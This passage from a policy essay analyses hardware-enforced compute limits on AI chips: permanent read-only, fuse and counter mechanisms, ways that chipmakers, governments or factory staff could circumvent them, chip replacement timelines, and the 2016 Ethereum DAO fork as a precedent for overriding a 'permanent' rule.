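A faction that wanted to stop D without a general halt would try to remove the limit. Petrie and Aarne allow updates to change how the chip accepts later updates, so two updates would be enough. Version 8 leaves every cap unchanged but deletes the code that prevents rules from using device identities. It is the same on every chip and forbids nothing that was previously permitted, so it passes both a uniformity check and a ratchet. Version 9 then blocks D's 50,000 chips by serial number.

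Petrie and Aarne say that a commitment never to deploy certain updates would need "unmodifiable structure" in the chip's checking code. Three kinds of hardware could provide it. Read-only memory holds code that the factory builds into the chip's circuitry, so nobody can rewrite it. Fuses are tiny links that a chip or factory can blow once and never restore. A one-way counter stores a number that can only rise.

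| Part of the limit | Where it could sit | What goes wrong if an update can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Code that checks signatures and compares new caps with old ones | Read-only memory | One update removes the check |
| Code that counts operations and withholds device identity | Read-only memory | The authority counts D's work twice or reads its serial numbers |
| Fingerprints of the signers' public keys | Fuses, blown at the factory | A majority replaces the minority's keys |
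| Lowest and highest caps allowed | Fuses or read-only memory | The authority widens the bounds |
| Latest version number | One-way counter | An owner reinstalls an old ruleset |

Fuses could also enforce a ratchet directly. Suppose a chip starts with a cap of 10^24 operations and has 16 fuses, each of which raises the cap by 78% when it blows. Blowing all 16 raises the cap to 10^28. An update can make the chip blow another fuse, but even a properly signed update can't repair a blown one, so the cap can never fall.

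Nobody could repair mistakes in the permanent code, but some evidence suggests that manufacturers can make short security code very reliable. Petrie and Aarne note that the security code on the small control processors in Nvidia's chips appears to be formally verified, meaning engineers have proved mathematically that it behaves as specified.

Permanent keys are a harder problem. Quantum computers may one day break the signature methods in common use, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that faster AI progress could make this happen sooner. If the fixed keys relied on a broken method, anyone could sign updates for the fleet, so the chips should use quantum-resistant signatures from the start. A signer might also lose its key or cease to exist. The factory could store spare keys and let the remaining signers blow a fuse to activate one, but whoever held that spare could then sign updates.

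Some methods of building trust conflict with making the limit permanent. Petrie and Aarne suggest running some of the checks on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, because inspectors may find its regular structure easier to examine. But a limit in reconfigurable circuits is no more permanent than one in software, so the fixed code would need separate circuitry that can't be reconfigured.

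### Who could still get round it

The chipmaker is the most obvious key holder who could remove the limit. If the read-only code only checks for a signature from the maker's root key, as in ordinary secure boot, the maker can replace all the code that loads after it, including the limit. To stop this, the limit has to be in the read-only code itself, or that code has to require the outside signers' approval as well as the maker's.

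Even then, the limit would apply only to the guarantee processor. According to Petrie and Aarne, each Nvidia AI chip reportedly contains 10 to 40 small processors that run their own firmware, and one of them helps run a management system with access to everything in the chip. Other components on the same board, made by other companies, also have updatable firmware. A manufacturer could sign an update for one of these that slowed D's chips, and the guarantee processor would not block it. A government could order the manufacturer to do so, as the FBI tried to make Apple sign software for one phone. D could refuse the update, unless the manufacturer had hidden the instruction in an earlier one that D had already installed. The limit would mean little unless the same publication rules covered all the firmware that can stop the chip.

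Someone could also plant a weakness at the design stage. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rival countries design the system together and that each explain every choice, so that a choice without a good technical reason would stand out.

A factory worker could also program different fuses into the chips meant for D. Aarne and Petrie propose locking the production machines to the approved design, with any change needing authorisation from a representative of an international body. Each major bloc would keep a person on site, and someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie think an attacker would then find it easier to tamper with finished chips than with production.

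The quickest design to deploy may also be the easiest to undo. If the guarantee processor is in the replaceable network card, as Petrie and Aarne prefer, a government could order every data centre in its territory to fit a card without the limit. If removing the card triggered the tamper response, the government would destroy the chips it wanted to control. If the enclosure only recorded the tampering, the swap would succeed but would not be secret.

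### Replacing the chips

Governments that can't change the chips already sold could require every new chip to accept per-device licences, then wait for the old ones to lose their importance. Based on Epoch AI's estimate, this would take 2.7 to 3.9 years from the launch of the new generation. The wait might be longer if growth in computing power slowed, because old chips would stay competitive for longer.

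How the limit is built affects how soon chips without it could be made. If the factory activates the limit by blowing a fuse, a government can order the factory to leave that fuse intact in the next batch. If the limit is in read-only memory, the manufacturer has to change the chip's design, which could delay the first chips without the limit by months or years. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding new features to all the leading designs would take one to four years, though removing one is presumably easier.

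The old chips would keep working, but they would soon provide only a small part of total computing power. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI finding that the combined computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and all the new chips lacked the limit, the protected chips would provide about 11% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. D could keep its 50,000 protected chips, or buy new ones without the protection.

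Countries in the supply chain might prevent the change. Aarne and Petrie point out that no state can make frontier chips alone, and that an agreement could keep it that way. If the lenses came from one country, the memory from another and the finished chips from a third, any of them could refuse to help make chips without the limit. This is another veto, and it fails if the suppliers belong to the same faction.

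### Ethereum's exception

In 2016 the developers and users of Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs as well as record payments, overrode its ledger to take back one party's gains. Users had expected the ledger to be irreversible. According to Fortune (2016), it is a blockchain's very nature that executed transactions can't be reversed, even when somebody has exploited a flaw.

One of the programs, The DAO, was an investment fund that held its investors' ether, Ethereum's currency. Investors could call a function to split off their share into a new fund. On 17 June an attacker called this function again before the first call had finished, and so collected the same ether many times in one transaction. In *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016), posted during the theft, Buterin told users that the attacker could not yet withdraw the money from the new fund. That delay gave people time to argue about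 a response.

The developers first proposed freezing the money. Szilágyi (2016) explained in *DAO Wars* that this needed only a majority of the miners, who ran the computers that extended the ledger, and that the miners could amend or remove the freeze at any time. But according to CriptoNoticias, the code for the freeze had vulnerabilities that would have opened the network to attack. The developers then turned to a hard fork, a change that the old software would reject. Anyone who kept the old version would end up on a separate ledger.

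Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that neither it nor any other single body could decide whether to fork. The foundation would use an online vote to choose the default setting in Geth, its main software. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reported 87% in favour, apparently a share of the votes cast, and gave no turnout. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, put the miners' support at roughly 85%. On 20 July, 33 days after the attack, the new software moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which The DAO's investors could claim refunds.

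Ethereum's DAO fork is the closest real example of a rule that names its target. Detrio (2017), in *EIP-779*, notes that the fork left every general rule of the protocol unchanged and made a single "irregular state change". The software contained a list of 116 accounts and emptied them at a set moment. One was the account that Buterin had identified in June as holding the stolen ether. The general rules stayed uniform, but Ethereum's users had made an exception in the software they all ran.

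The dissenters could keep the old rule because nobody could force them to install the new software. Their ledger, on which the transfer never took place, became Ethereum Classic. They declared it "truly free from censorship, fraud or third party interference". Users didn't have to choose a side, since anyone who had ether before the fork now had it on both ledgers.

But most of the support went to the altered ledger. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) said the foundation would focus its resources on that ledger and most software would select it by default. Even users who wanted the old ledger were told to update and then had to start the program with a special option. Fortune reported that Ethereum's developers had lobbied for the fork and that critics accused some of its supporters of conflicts of interest.

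A limit built into a chip's read-only memory would be much harder to override quickly than Ethereum's rules were. No vote could alter that memory in 33 days, and the shorter estimate for replacing a chip generation is about thirty times as long. If the limit is only in firmware, though, the chips are easier to change than Ethereum was. The fork needed thousands of people to install new software, while a three-of-five authority needs three signatures, and an owner whose ruleset is about to expire can't stay on the old version.

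The exception was also popular because it returned stolen money to the people who had lost it. The first proposal to remove a limit on chips might have a similarly good reason, such as stopping a smuggler or a terrorist group with 10,000 stolen chips. If the authority removed the limit to stop them, it could also stop D.
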